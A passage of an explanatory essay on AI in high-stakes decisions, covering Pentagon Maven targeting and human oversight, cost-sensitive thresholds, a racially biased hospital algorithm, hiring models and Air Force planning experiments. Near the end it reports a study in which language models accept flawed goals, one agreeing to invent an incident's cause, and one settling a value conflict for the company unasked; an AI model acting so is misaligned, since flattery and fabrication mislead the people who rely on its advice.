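Next, the program helps match the target to a weapon. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and compares nearby forces by how soon they could strike, how far away they are and how much fuel they need. An algorithm can propose and rank these forces. The ranking is a decision aid, like those that made students in the battlefield experiment less accurate when the advice was wrong. The danger is probably smaller here, because a computer can calculate travel time and fuel well and an officer can check the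 answer.

The choice of weapon also affects who else gets hurt, since a larger bomb destroys more of the street. The constraints CSIS mentions all concern the attacking force, but other software may account for people nearby. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists estimating collateral damage among the targeting tasks that AI tools now assist or perform.

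The user can then order the strike from the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this sequence used to require eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. That was slow and, as Probasco notes, left room for error, but it also meant that more people handled each target. Someone copying coordinates by hand might notice that they belong to a hospital. A specialist makes a similar point in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, saying that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached its answer.

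Maven can show different data and screens to people with different roles, so a command can keep the analyst, the approving officer and the firing unit separate, although the demonstrations can give the impression that one person does everything. How much this separation helps depends on what each person sees. An officer who receives only the analyst's label, without the image, can approve the decision but can hardly check it.

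After the strike, users watch its effects through drones and other sensors, and Maven stores the damage assessments, which may not show what the AI contributed. Airwars, a non-profit that records civilian harm, asked Central Command whether AI had caused the error in a February 2024 strike that killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* ("A human in the loop, only on paper"; Antipov, 2026) reports that the military has said it cannot determine exactly how far AI took part in particular strikes. Unless someone records which targets a model found first, the military cannot use its mistakes to learn how often the models mislead people.

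### Twenty people and a thousand targets

The US Army refined Maven in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad. The exercises start with basic simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets. They ran alongside a 90-day development cycle, so soldiers could try new software and tell the developers what went wrong.

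Probasco's team interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. With Maven, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. This is impressive because many people regard the older cell as the most efficient in American military history, but the comparison only covers efficiency. Probasco does not report how many targets either cell got wrong, and nobody lived near the practice targets used in the exercise.

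Army leaders now want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. In a cell of 20 people, that would leave 72 seconds of one person's time for each decision.

In the war against Iran, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). General Michael Kurilla had championed Scarlet Dragon at the 18th Airborne and later led Central Command. He said in a CNN report on the ABC 17 News site that Central Command had built a system able to attack over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and that his successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, was using it against Iran. The number of targets hit in Iran can't be compared directly with the army's hourly goal, which counts decisions.

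It is hard to tell how much of the first day's total was due to AI. CSIS calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Cooper described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 "shock and awe" assault on Iraq, which the United States carried out without Maven. Both could be right if the tenfold figure measures something like targets per staff member, but CSIS does not say so. Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that a country could fight a war without AI, though it would be "less desirable".

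### What language models added

Computer vision identifies objects in images. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let Maven's users ask the system questions in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that these models can help analysts interpret what an enemy intends and develop possible courses of action. They can also look for patterns over time across thousands of detections. Palantir's documentation also describes tools for analysing uploaded documents and for building assistants that use an organisation's information.

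Anthropic's Claude was the first language model in Maven. The Pentagon moved to drop it in 2026 after Anthropic refused to remove limits on its use for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

An unnamed official at the same agency told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This is one person's estimate, and it is unclear what the official was comparing it with.

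A language model's answers are also harder to check than a yellow box, which an analyst can compare with the image underneath in seconds. A suggestion that a convoy is preparing an ambush may rest on dozens of detections and messages, and the analyst has to go back through them to check it properly.

Translation poses a similar problem earlier in the process. Khlaaf describes an Associated Press investigation into the Israeli military's use of language models to translate intercepted Arabic messages. In one case, a model apparently confused a word for "payment" with "payload", which put people on a target list. Somebody caught the mistake, but an officer who received only the list would have had no reason to suspect a translation error, because the list would not have included the message.

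Software agents can now connect several of these steps. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an AI agent received detections from drone sensors and produced recommendations. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on another such tool. The specialist in Air & Space Forces Magazine describes users who ask AI which targets to attack, what to attack them with and how to build the kill chains. If the users accept the answers, the AI has done most of the target step before a commander sees anything to approve.

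### Does a human still make the decision?

In a statement on X on 11 March 2026, Cooper gave the official answer: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). He said AI turns processes that used to take hours or days into seconds. According to a commentary in Global Security Review, analysts verify the intelligence, legal teams review the proposed strike, and a commander makes the final decision and remains responsible for it.

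Retired officers generally defend this arrangement. Joseph Votel, a former general, told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can process large amounts of data much faster than people can. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told the site that the United States does not use AI to replace humans, but that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to do so, for example with weapons that detect movement and fire automatically.

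The terms for human control are less settled than these assurances suggest. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, says commanders must remain the "final arbiters of lethal force". It calls this keeping a human on the loop, a term that normally means a much weaker safeguard than the one Cooper promised.

The main challenge to the official account came in July 2026 from Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive project made with the AI Now Institute. It follows a fictional operation through six stages of its own: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and assessment.

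In the story, software flags a disused community centre because unmarked trucks keep visiting it. A phone enters the area and sends a message, which a program translates as including the words "launching soon". The analyst cannot read the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. The system matches the phone to a man named Christo and rates the likelihood that he belongs to the enemy army at seven out of ten, which is enough to classify him as a member. With three minutes to review Christo's social media posts, contacts and movements, the analyst skips some of the evidence and confirms the score. Commanders quickly approve a surveillance drone. Its software picks out people loading what look like crates, and the analyst concludes they are probably moving weapons. An urgent recommendation to strike follows.

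People accept the important outputs throughout this story, so the story is compatible with what Cooper said. The dispute is over whether accepting an output counts as making a decision. In Khlaaf's view, the distinction between systems that advise and weapons that choose their own targets is superficial in practice, because people under pressure tend to approve what the AI recommends. Antipov reports that Sophia Goodfriend, a co-author of the project, likewise argues that an operator can be present without being able to check the machine's conclusions. By the time anyone looks at the evidence, other programs have collected, filtered and translated it.

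Antipov adds that the project's creators invented the operation because real military systems are secret. That is reasonable, but it also let them make the translator unavailable and set the limit at three minutes. Airwars states that advanced militaries already use the kinds of AI in the story, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. This does not show that any of them combines all these programs in one operation, or that Maven gives people scores like Christo's.

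The story is most persuasive about how mistakes accumulate. If five outputs are each 90 per cent likely to be right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 59 per cent. Extra evidence can also expose a mistake. If the drone had shown people unloading chairs for a wedding, the analyst would have had good reason to doubt the translation. But an analyst who has already confirmed that Christo is an enemy fighter may take almost any crate as further proof.

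The disagreement would be easier to resolve with figures on how often American staff reject Maven's labels, how long they spend on them and how often they turn out to be right. Without such figures, Cooper's statement identifies who has formal authority, and the Airwars story describes one way that authority could become meaningless. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics gave this warning at a Washington hearing in September 2026. The hearing came months after an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. AI's role in that strike, if any, remains unclear.

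### When the machine starts the process

The Pentagon approved a revised joint targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg described the contents in June after seeing internal documents. According to Amoussou's (2026) summary of Bloomberg's report, *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, the existing procedures are based on a human operator initiating each action, but in the new version the Pentagon anticipates systems in which AI could initiate some steps under human supervision.

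A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Bloomberg that the revision took several years and accounted for recent operations and advances in AI. A defense official said the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and military leaders keep control of every engagement.

This assurance is compatible with the reported change, because a machine can start a step without completing it. If a program turns a drone's camera towards a suspicious truck without waiting for an order, it has started the fix step. If the truck is harmless, the main drawback is that the camera was not watching something else. A program that nominates the truck, pairs it with an aircraft and sends the proposal to a commander has gone much further. The commander can still refuse, but the program has selected which target gets the commander's attention.

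At the engage step, human supervision could mean that a weapon fires unless someone objects in time. The official's statement rules this out for the tools the Pentagon uses now but leaves open what the new doctrine would permit for later ones.

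## Who should set the goal and decide which errors are tolerable?

In military targeting, the commander sets the goal before anyone looks for a target. Clinics and employers also set goals, often without writing them down. Of the six stages, setting the goal is probably where a machine's skill helps least. Even if a program becomes very good at estimating the chance that a shadow on an X-ray is cancer, the clinic must still decide how many healthy women it will alarm to find one more tumour.

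Few organisations ask this question directly. Instead, someone sets much of the goal by choosing the score at which the program raises an alert or the database column it learns to predict.

### What a threshold implies

Suppose a program estimates the probability, p, that a woman has breast cancer, and a clinic has to decide whether to recall her. A recall does harm if she is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive, or false alarm. An all-clear letter does harm if she has cancer, so its expected cost is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative, or miss. Recalling her is the better choice when

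(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold for recall is a cancer probability of 1 / (1 + 19), or 5 per cent. The two harms need not be measured in money, because only their ratio affects the threshold. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general formula that also accounts for the consequences of correct decisions.

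| Act when the probability exceeds | How many times as bad a miss is as a false alarm |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 0.43 |

Nobody can work out the 19 from the scans. Medical studies can show how many years of life women lose to a late diagnosis and how anxious a recall makes them, but not how many weeks of anxiety are as bad as one lost year.

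Experts disagree widely about such ratios. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) discusses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The usual recommendation is a threshold of 10 per cent, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. But discussions with clinicians from different countries produced thresholds from 5 to 40 per cent. A 5 per cent threshold implies that a missed malignancy is 19 times as bad as a needless advanced operation, while a 40 per cent threshold implies that it is only one and a half times as bad. A woman with a 20 per cent risk could therefore get either operation, depending on her surgeon's threshold, even if every surgeon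 accepted the model's estimate.

A more accurate model would not end this disagreement. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX scored 0.91 on a standard measure of accuracy, meaning that it would rate a woman with a malignant tumour as riskier than a woman with a benign one 91 per cent of the time. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave this score unchanged, but doctors following the model would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

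If nobody chooses a threshold, the software usually applies a default. Standard learning methods maximise accuracy, and Elkan notes that they implicitly use a threshold of 50 per cent. In screening, that would treat a missed cancer as no worse than a needless recall. Some researchers instead look for the threshold that maximises the share of sick people the model catches plus the share of healthy people it clears. This gives the two shares equal importance, which Van Calster and colleagues say is almost never right in medicine.

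### How much harm may a commander accept?

The same arithmetic applies to identifying a military target, where a false alarm can kill a civilian. In the fictional operation that Airwars published, a score of seven out of ten was enough to classify Christo as a member of the enemy army. If that score were a true probability and led straight to a strike, the cut-off would imply that killing a civilian by mistake is only about 2.3 times as bad as letting a fighter go. Whoever sets the cut-off at seven has in effect chosen that ratio, though few commanders would endorse it.

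Some people would refuse to weigh the two at all. The threshold rule cannot accommodate that view, because it lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm. A commander who wants an absolute limit has to impose it separately.

The US military has used numerical limits on civilian harm. Adams (2017) describes the "noncombatant and civilian casualty cutoff value", the largest number of possible civilian casualties that a decision-maker is authorized to accept in one strike. According to Defense Daily, these limits came into wider use in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria under President Obama, and the Pentagon removed them from its doctrine in 2018.

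A commander who approves a strike that will probably kill two bystanders has chosen to accept those deaths, whether or not a manual sets a limit. A written limit at least lets other people object before the strike, although officers may come to treat it as an allowance. Software can estimate how many people are likely to be in a building at night, but it can't determine how many of their deaths the target would justify.

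When a military attacks quickly, tolerating a slightly higher error rate can lead to many more mistaken strikes. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Over that many strikes, one more mistake per hundred would mean 135 more mistaken strikes. Hudson objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. People would apply such a rule after a strike, but they would have to decide in advance how much harm should trigger it, which is part of setting the goal.

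### A health programme that predicted cost instead of illness

A badly chosen threshold is fairly easy to change once somebody notices it. A mistake in choosing what a program should predict can be harder to find, because the program may still pass the usual accuracy tests.

The best-documented case comes from American hospitals. Many run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because this help is expensive, they use software to find the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the extra help if the algorithm's risk score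 put them above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The program did not use race, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol than white patients with equal scores.

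This happened because the program predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, and the hospital treated this as a measure of need. The program predicted cost well for both groups. In the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so even a program that predicted cost perfectly would have underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower cost, including poverty (which makes it harder to reach a doctor), distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

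The researchers measured the effect by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients automatically identified for help rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

That simulation used illnesses that a program could not have known about in advance, so the researchers also trained three new models with the same method, changing only what each model predicted.

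| What the model predicted | Black share of the highest-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three targets are defensible, and each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. Yet the Black share nearly doubled from the first target to the last. An engineer who saw only the accuracy figures would have had little reason to think the choice of target mattered so much.

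The doctors did not correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say that the doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2 per cent. This is a clear example of people at a later stage failing to make up for a badly chosen goal, because the doctors had both the medical records and the authority to choose.

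Changing the goal worked much better. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer kept the same data and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent.

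### What counts as a good employee?

Employers often disagree about what they are looking for. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the example of a police force where some past officers were good at making arrests and others got on well with the community. A program can find which details in an application predict either quality, but somebody has to specify which kind of officer the force wants.

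*FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulator in which users define a good employee by deciding how much memory, processing speed, reasoning, attention and self-restraint matter. Each user creates two definitions, and the simulator trains a model on each, using real people's results on cognitive tests. Different definitions often produce major differences in the sex, age, education and nationality of the people selected.

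Developers often leave the definition of a good employee implicit. They ask an employer to name some good current employees, then train a model to find applicants with similar test results. The goal then becomes finding people who resemble those the employer already likes. Gala and colleagues suggest also using measures such as sales, time to promotion or length of tenure. These measures need care too, because if a company has treated women badly and many have left, a program that predicts tenure may learn to avoid hiring women.

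Two apparently similar targets can produce opposite biases. Suppose a prejudiced manager accepts women only if they are outstanding. A model that predicts whom the manager would accept will copy the prejudice. A model that predicts who performs well among the people accepted may favour women, because the accepted women were better than the accepted men. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) calls the first result "bias in, bias out" and the second "bias reversal", following earlier work by Rambachan and Roth.

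*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) has the best figures from a real employer. It examined how a Fortune 500 company chose people to interview for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, and compared the company's recruiters with two models. Both models predicted whether an applicant would get and accept an offer if interviewed. One picked the applicants with the best predictions, while the other gave extra credit to applicants whose predictions were uncertain, so that the company would learn more about unfamiliar kinds of candidate.

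| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share | Share hired after interview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Model that picked the best predictions | 4.2% | 32% (estimated) |
| Model that also valued learning | 24.3% | 27% (estimated) |

An employer that wants to fill this year's jobs might prefer the model with the higher hiring rate, while one that will be hiring for decades has more reason to learn about people it has overlooked. Past data can inform that choice, but the employer still has to decide how far ahead to plan.

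Li and colleagues also built a model that imitated the recruiters. Among people the company had interviewed, a high score from this model was almost no help in predicting who would be hired. Imitating past choices would thus have been a poor goal even for an employer that did not care about diversity. The study's main measure of success is the company's own hiring decision, which may itself be biased, but the two models also did better than the imitation model when judged by performance ratings and promotions for a small group of employees.

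Employers have another reason not to train a program to agree with their hiring managers if those managers will interview the shortlisted applicants anyway. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) argues that, of two equally accurate programs, an employer should choose the one whose scores agree less with the managers' assessments, because it adds information the managers don't already have.

### Can AI help people work out what they want?

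People often don't know their own goals, and this is the best reason for giving AI some part in this stage. The argument so far was based on the assumption that they do and only need to state them.

Even experts can be inconsistent. Elkan found a contradiction in the table of costs published with a set of German loan data. The table listed a cost of 1 for refusing a reliable customer and 0 for refusing an unreliable one, although the bank ends up with the same amount of money either way. The error doesn't change which loans the bank should refuse, but it makes the total costs wrong. A program could catch such mistakes.

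A program could also help people discover their preferences by asking about concrete cases. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* describes a man who would want a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was at least 20 per cent. By the threshold rule, he considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy. If he had earlier called it 20 times as bad, a program could point out the conflict and ask which answer he meant. A program can also show the consequences of several goals side by side. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) proposes a general way to measure how much the choice among reasonable targets affects individuals and the gaps between groups. A hospital with such a tool might have noticed the problem with predicting cost before it enrolled anyone.

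*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tests whether language models can find what is unclear in managers' instructions. The researchers wrote 30 business scenarios, each with three kinds of ambiguity. In one scenario, a company's founding rules banned features that make users psychologically dependent, but its new investor wanted users to return as often as possible every day.

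Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 95.6 per cent of the ambiguities, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 92.2 per cent, GPT-5.1 87.8 per cent and DeepSeek 3.2 83.3 per cent. But random guessing would have scored 75 per cent on average, because the researchers gave the models a list of four kinds of ambiguity and told them to choose exactly three for each scenario.

Three management experts then answered the models' questions, and Gemini made a decision with none, most or all of the ambiguities resolved. Another model, Claude, graded the decisions. The average score for following the constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 out of 5 when the experts had resolved everything, but the score for how easy the advice was to carry out hardly changed. A manager who gave unclear instructions would therefore have received a plan that looked about as practical as one based on clear instructions.

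In the example about dependent users, the model noticed the conflict and asked which side should win, and the expert chose the users' long-term health. But when Gemini had to decide without an answer, it declared that the founding rules must override the investor's demand and based its plan on that. Many people would agree with this choice, but the model had made it for the company.

Ozturk Birim and colleagues also tested the models for sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user who is wrong. They gave each model three bad instructions. In one, they defined "broad market adoption" of a product meant to relieve loneliness worldwide as 100 users in the first month. In another, they demanded that half of a company's bottle customers switch to tubes while bottle sales stayed the same. In the last, they told the model to invent the cause of an incident to meet a deadline. Claude objected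 to all three. Gemini and GPT accepted the target of 100 users but refused to invent a cause, and DeepSeek accepted all three instructions.

One scenario for each kind of flaw is too little evidence to rank the models, which all date from 2025. The demand about bottles may not be impossible, since new customers could replace those who switched. Still, three of the four models accepted a plainly inadequate goal, so a manager who relies on AI to question the goal may just get a detailed plan for pursuing it.

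The same risk arises when patients and doctors consult language models. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite research by Fanous and others that tested models on mathematics and medical advice and found that larger models were more sycophantic. A model that advises for or against a biopsy has to weigh a missed cancer against a needless procedure, even if its developers never wrote down a ratio between the two. If it adjusts that ratio to suit whoever is asking, a nervous patient and a cost-conscious insurer could receive different advice about the same risk, each with convincing reasons. Asking the model separately for the probability of cancer and the ratio it assumed would make this easier to notice.

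### Whose judgement should count?

The person who bears the consequences has a strong claim to set the ratio. Before ovarian surgery, a patient can say how much she fears an unnecessary operation, and Van Calster and colleagues accept that the right threshold may vary with patients' preferences. When a screening programme uses one threshold for everybody, a public authority has to choose it on their behalf. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, want developers to work with the people their programs are likely to affect, and propose a rotating panel to investigate the results. That could work for screening and perhaps for hiring. People who live near a military target will have no such panel, so it is more important that a commander or government answers publicly for the harm it is willing to accept.

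In the hospital case, the manufacturer chose to predict cost, as much of the industry did, and the hospital adopted that goal along with the software. Before buying such a program, a hospital can ask what the program predicts, have its own doctors check whether that is what they want to know, and name someone to be responsible for the thresholds.

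## What is left for a person to decide when AI draws up the options?

Once somebody has set the goal, a person or a program has to list the options that could meet it. If a program does this, the person making the final decision can still choose from the list or reject all of it. The value of that power depends on which good options are missing and on what happens if the person rejects everything.

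### What a shortlist leaves out

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 20 of them would do it well. A screening tool passes 14 of the 20 to a recruiter, along with 86 unsuitable applicants. The other six are among the 900 people it rejects. A recruiter who reads only the shortlist can weed out the 86 but, however skilled, cannot find the six.

Statisticians call the share of suitable candidates that a stage lets through its recall. The recall of a whole pipeline is the product of the recalls at each stage:

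total recall = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

Each r is the share of suitable people reaching a stage who also pass it. If the tool passes 70 per cent of suitable people, the recruiter passes 80 per cent of those, and the manager passes 90 per cent of those who remain, the share who pass all three stages is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50 per cent. Even if the recruiter and manager passed every suitable person they saw, the share would be only 70 per cent.

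Recruiters complain when they see unsuitable people on the shortlist, but nobody complains about the six suitable people who were left out, because nobody at the company knows about them. The supplier responds to the complaints by making the tool stricter, which usually shuts out more suitable people too.

An employer with one vacancy still has 14 good people to choose from, so the six left out bear most of the loss. A doctor usually has a single correct diagnosis to find, so a list that omits it is of little use, however long.

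Some employers try to correct the shortlist by requiring equal numbers of men and women on it. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* tests this rule in simulations based on nearly 800,000 applications to eight technology firms, and finds that the rule may hardly change who gets hired. When fewer women apply, the tool has to go further down its ranking of women to fill their half of the list. A manager who ranks applicants much as the tool does will then rank many of those women low. The rule works best when the manager's ranking differs from the tool's.

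### Accepting an offer because the alternative is worse

Control over the options also gives power over people who know exactly what they want. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed this with a model of local budgets. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. The official wants to spend as much as possible, and most voters want to spend less. But if voters reject it, spending reverts to a level set in law, which may be zero.

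The same logic applies when one reviewer judges options on a line from 0 to 10. The reviewer's ideal is 5, and options get worse for the reviewer the further they are from it. If rejecting the proposal leads to 9, which is four steps from the ideal, the reviewer will accept anything within four steps of 5, from 1 to 9. A proposer who wants 1 can therefore propose 1 and get it. If rejection led to 6 instead, the reviewer would accept only options from 4 to 6, and the same proposer could do no better than 4. In general, a reviewer with ideal m and fallback q accepts everything between m − |q − m| and m + |q − m|, so a veto protects the reviewer more when the fallback is closer to the ideal.

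Oregon later provided a test. Before 1987, school spending there often fell to zero or a very low level if voters rejected a levy. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

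A program can have the same effect without intent. If its designers rewarded it for fast strikes, it will tend to propose whichever aircraft is nearest, even if a slower one carries a smaller bomb. If the officer rejects the proposal, the launcher may escape, just as a job may stay empty for another month if a hiring manager rejects a candidate. Time pressure makes the consequences of rejecting a proposal worse, so the same person will accept a wider range of proposals.

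The model assumes that the proposer knows what the voters want, but many programs lack this information. A tool that learns from past approvals comes closer, since those approvals indicate what people will accept. The model also assumes that the reviewer's ideal is fixed, but *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that AI can influence which options people regard as realistic or responsible. An officer who sees proposals between 1 and 2 every day may start to think of 2 as moderate.

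Committees may be easier to steer than individuals. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a proposer who can make a series of proposals to a voting body, fitting each one to the result of the last vote. In many settings the proposer gets her favourite outcome whatever the starting point, even if the voters see what she is doing, because different majorities can approve different steps. A lone officer is safer in this respect because nobody can outvote them.

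A longer list does not necessarily help. If ten options all lie between 1 and 2, a reviewer with a fallback of 9 will choose 2 and may feel they had plenty of choice.

### Ten plans in eight seconds

Since 2025, the US Air Force has been testing the use of AI to draft options in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams usually have about two weeks to build tools for one part of battle planning, and military crews work through simulated problems with and without the tools. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the Air Force said the tools in the first experiment made planning seven times faster without adding mistakes. The table shows what officers and official accounts reported about the next three experiments.

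| Experiment | What the tools did | People alone | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matched weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Drew up courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% of options viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool |
| MASH, May 2026 | Did both of these, after working out what could be done about a target | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in the same time, by one captain's account |

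Officers described the quality of the DASH 2 options differently. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that the software was about as accurate as humans. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that a tool might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. Such mistakes are hard to spot unless the reviewer knows the weapon well.

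Both accounts can be true, since human planners also make mistakes. But if a tool makes errors at the same rate as human planners and produces 30 times as many options, it also produces 30 times as many bad ones. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, about 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, and a single correction would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, about 90 of the 300 options for each problem would be invalid.

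Reading 6,000 options in an hour would leave 0.6 seconds for each. The tools ranked them, so the crews could concentrate on the top few. An excellent option ranked 200th therefore has little more chance of being considered than the applicant ranked 200th.

The DASH 3 figures look much stronger. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the best tool produced viable and tactically valid options 97 per cent of the time, twice the human rate. However, Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare, although most had trained for air operations. The company behind the best tool had also reworked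 all the briefing data so that its software could read it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use. The comparison is therefore better evidence about tired people working from a 20-page briefing than about experienced planners doing their usual work, though people in real wars also face unfamiliar problems while tired.

A commander needs to know the list's recall as well as its viability. Viability measures how many of the listed options would work, whereas recall would measure how often the list included the option that an expert with plenty of time would have wanted. The best evidence on recall comes from the participants, at least one of whom found that the tools widened his options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, but a satellite might do the job without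 putting the aircraft in danger. He saw the tools' purpose as finding options that people "wouldn't have otherwise thought of".

The MASH experiment connected tools from different companies, so that one tool's output became the next one's input. This narrows the options before any person sees a plan. If the first tool never suggests jamming a radar, the second will not search for an aircraft that can do it. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*) that he wants computers to consider every possibility so that staff can offer commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions".

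In September 2026 the Air Force announced the results of another DASH experiment. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, does not report what share of the options were viable, but quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Viability will be harder to score on such problems because two competent officers may want different things, and it will matter more whether the AI's options include what each of them would have wanted.

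### An AI interviewer and a human decision

A program can also collect the evidence without choosing whom the decision-maker considers. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) tested this with a recruitment firm that received 70,884 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines between March and June 2025. The firm found 67,056 of them eligible and randomly assigned 40,103 to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to one with a human recruiter. The rest could choose, and 78 per cent chose the AI. In every case, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer.

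| Outcome, as a share of all applicants assigned | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 10,000 applicants, AI interviews led to about 103 more offers and 80 more people still at work a month later, so the recruiters were not just making extra offers to people who soon left. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not fall. When the researchers asked the firm's recruiters to predict the results, 48 per cent expected lower retention with AI interviews and only 13 per cent expected higher.

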